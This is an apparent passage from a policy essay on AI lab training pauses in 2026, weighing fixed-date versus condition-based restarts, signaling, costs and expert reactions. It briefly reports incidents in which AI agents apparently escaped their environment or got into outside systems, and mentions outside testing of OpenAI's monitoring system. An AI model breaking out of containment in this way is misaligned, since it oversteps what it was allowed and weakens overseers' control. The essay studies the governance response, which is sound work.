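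Outsiders who can check a company's work directly may not need a long pause as proof that it is sincere. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how much they can find out about workers directly. In the model, some highly productive workers skip the signal and better-informed firms hire them anyway. Likewise, if outside evaluators had seen an AI company's computing records and tested the repair, the company could restart after two weeks and still be believed, but only by people who trust the evaluators.

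A quick repair can also be inadequate. In July, OpenAI repaired its crashed server and resumed its hacking evaluations within three days. Not For Private Gain lists "how quickly to resume training and evaluation" after a partial repair among the decisions OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for. Waiting a few more days might not have helped if staff had made the same repair. Testing whether the agents could get out again would have been more useful.

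### Fixed dates, conditions and minimum periods

A pause can end on a fixed date, when the company meets a condition, or only once both have happened. The best-known proposal for a fixed period is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Longterm Wiki, more than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed.

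Anyone can check whether a fixed date has arrived, rivals can plan around it, and the company cannot reach it sooner by choosing an easier test. But the date doesn't depend on whether the fault has been fixed. The company might find the fault in the second week and then wait for months, or it might restart on time with the fault still there. If the work takes longer than expected, somebody has to extend the pause, as the flu researchers did when their 60-day pause grew to 369 days.

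*Coordinated Pausing* proposes instead that a pause end when a condition is met. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. All of them put safety precautions in place before resuming. OpenAI's September guidelines similarly call for safety documentation before a frontier RL run continues, however long that takes.

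The main argument for a restart condition is that nobody knows how long safety research will take. *We're not ready*, an essay about pausing, argues that adequate protection would require breakthroughs in alignment science that "we can't put a timeline on", and that even decades might not be enough. That uncertainty is a strong reason not to promise that a model will be safe by a particular date. It also means that a strict condition might keep a company from restarting for years, which gives the company a reason to prefer a vague one. Freedman expected the length and robustness of OpenAI's efforts to depend partly on market pressures, and a vague condition would let those pressures influence when a company restarts.

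In a combined pause, the company may restart only when a minimum period has ended and it has met a condition. Anthropic's pretraining delay comes close to this, with its six-week minimum and possible extension. The minimum is clear, but only Anthropic can judge whether it has made enough progress.

It would make more sense to base the minimum pause on how long outsiders need to check the work than on its value as a signal. To work as a signal in the example, the minimum would have to be longer than six weeks, which would waste the time of any company with a quick repair. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system. A three-week minimum would give evaluators time for a similar test before the restart, even if the company finished its repairs in four days. Staff would also have less reason to rush their own tests, because passing early would not bring the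 restart forward.

A minimum period also has a drawback. If every declared pause had to last three weeks, a company might avoid declaring one for a small fault that it could fix in an afternoon. The minimum should apply only after serious events, such as a model getting into an outside system. For lesser faults, the company could restart as soon as it met its restart condition.

A combined pause also needs a schedule of public updates. If the company had not met its condition after three weeks, it could publish what remained to be done and the date of its next update. The public would then know that the pause was still in force, and the company would not have to guess when it would end.

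### How long were the halts of 2026?

OpenAI's two-week halt and its 11-day halt in September were both much shorter than 6 weeks. This is not evidence that OpenAI was insincere, because the 6 weeks came from invented figures. An outsider would need to know what each halt cost per week to calculate a real figure, and OpenAI has not published that.

The closest public figure is for the investigation after the Hugging Face incident. Forlini reported that experts estimated the computing OpenAI used for it cost $4 million to $15 million. That excludes the cost of delaying any training. OpenAI's planned spending gives a very rough idea of the possible scale. eWeek cites an estimate of $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years, or about $3 billion a week on average. If a halt left 3 percent of that capacity idle, it would waste about $90 million a week. But the real cost of idle chips may have been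 far lower, because spending is probably below average in the early years and OpenAI could have used the chips for something else.

Delays to future models may have cost OpenAI more than the idle chips did. Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause affected later releases, according to The Next Web. So customers had little reason to notice the pause at the time. Outsiders cannot tell how late those releases will be without knowing the original schedule.

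OpenAI's 11-day halt in September may have set back its research more than the earlier two-week halt did. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Research agents generally need tools, and during the September halt OpenAI also stopped running its latest models with tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese report. OpenAI may have used older models instead, so it is hard to estimate how much research it lost.

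OpenAI also gave up a training run in September. According to 北京商报, it said that it would not resume the run in which the incident happened and would start a new one with more alignment work. Abandoning a run means losing the training already done, and an evaluator could check the saved copies to confirm that nobody had continued it. This may be better evidence of seriousness than the 11-day length of the halt, though its value depends on how much training OpenAI threw away. 北京商报 also dates the incident to 20 September, the day the halt began, so the company seems to have reacted within a day.

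OpenAI later said that the September halt had set it back against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. Altman had made a similar point about a week before the halt began. He thought that focusing on safety would require some sacrifice but would be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He may well have been sincere, but an insincere company would also want a pause to win public confidence.

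Several commentators cared more about how companies used a pause than how long it lasted. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that "pacing buys time, not safety", according to eWeek. Steven Adler told Nolan that companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which "still seem to be missing". Adam Gleave, who heads the safety organisation FAR.AI, was more positive about OpenAI's new measures. He thought they were probably enough to stop current agents from causing harm if OpenAI implemented them well, but he questioned whether the company would keep pace with more capable agents. None of the three proposed a minimum number of weeks.

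BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) reported that experts interviewed by a Russian business radio station questioned whether OpenAI was ready to let competitors gain on it, and thought that public relations might have played a part in the September halt. The halt was still open-ended when they commented. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for coordinated limits on AI development. Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist asks for an AI slowdown* pointed out that his essay gave no length for a pause and no numerical trigger.

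Outsiders often learned the length of a halt too late to use it as evidence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Altman had said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI did not disclose until 18 August that its RL halt had lasted two weeks. When it announced the September halt, it gave no end date and said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged, according to Condon.

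The September restart was announced so late that, just before the announcement, the halt appeared to have lasted 33 days instead of 11. Anyone who judged OpenAI's sincerity by the length of the halt would have given the company too much credit.

Anthropic's "several weeks" in the summer is too vague to compare with OpenAI's two weeks. The pretraining delay is the only one of these stops whose minimum length a company announced before that time had passed. In January, only people with access to Anthropic's computing records will be able to check whether pretraining waited the full six weeks.
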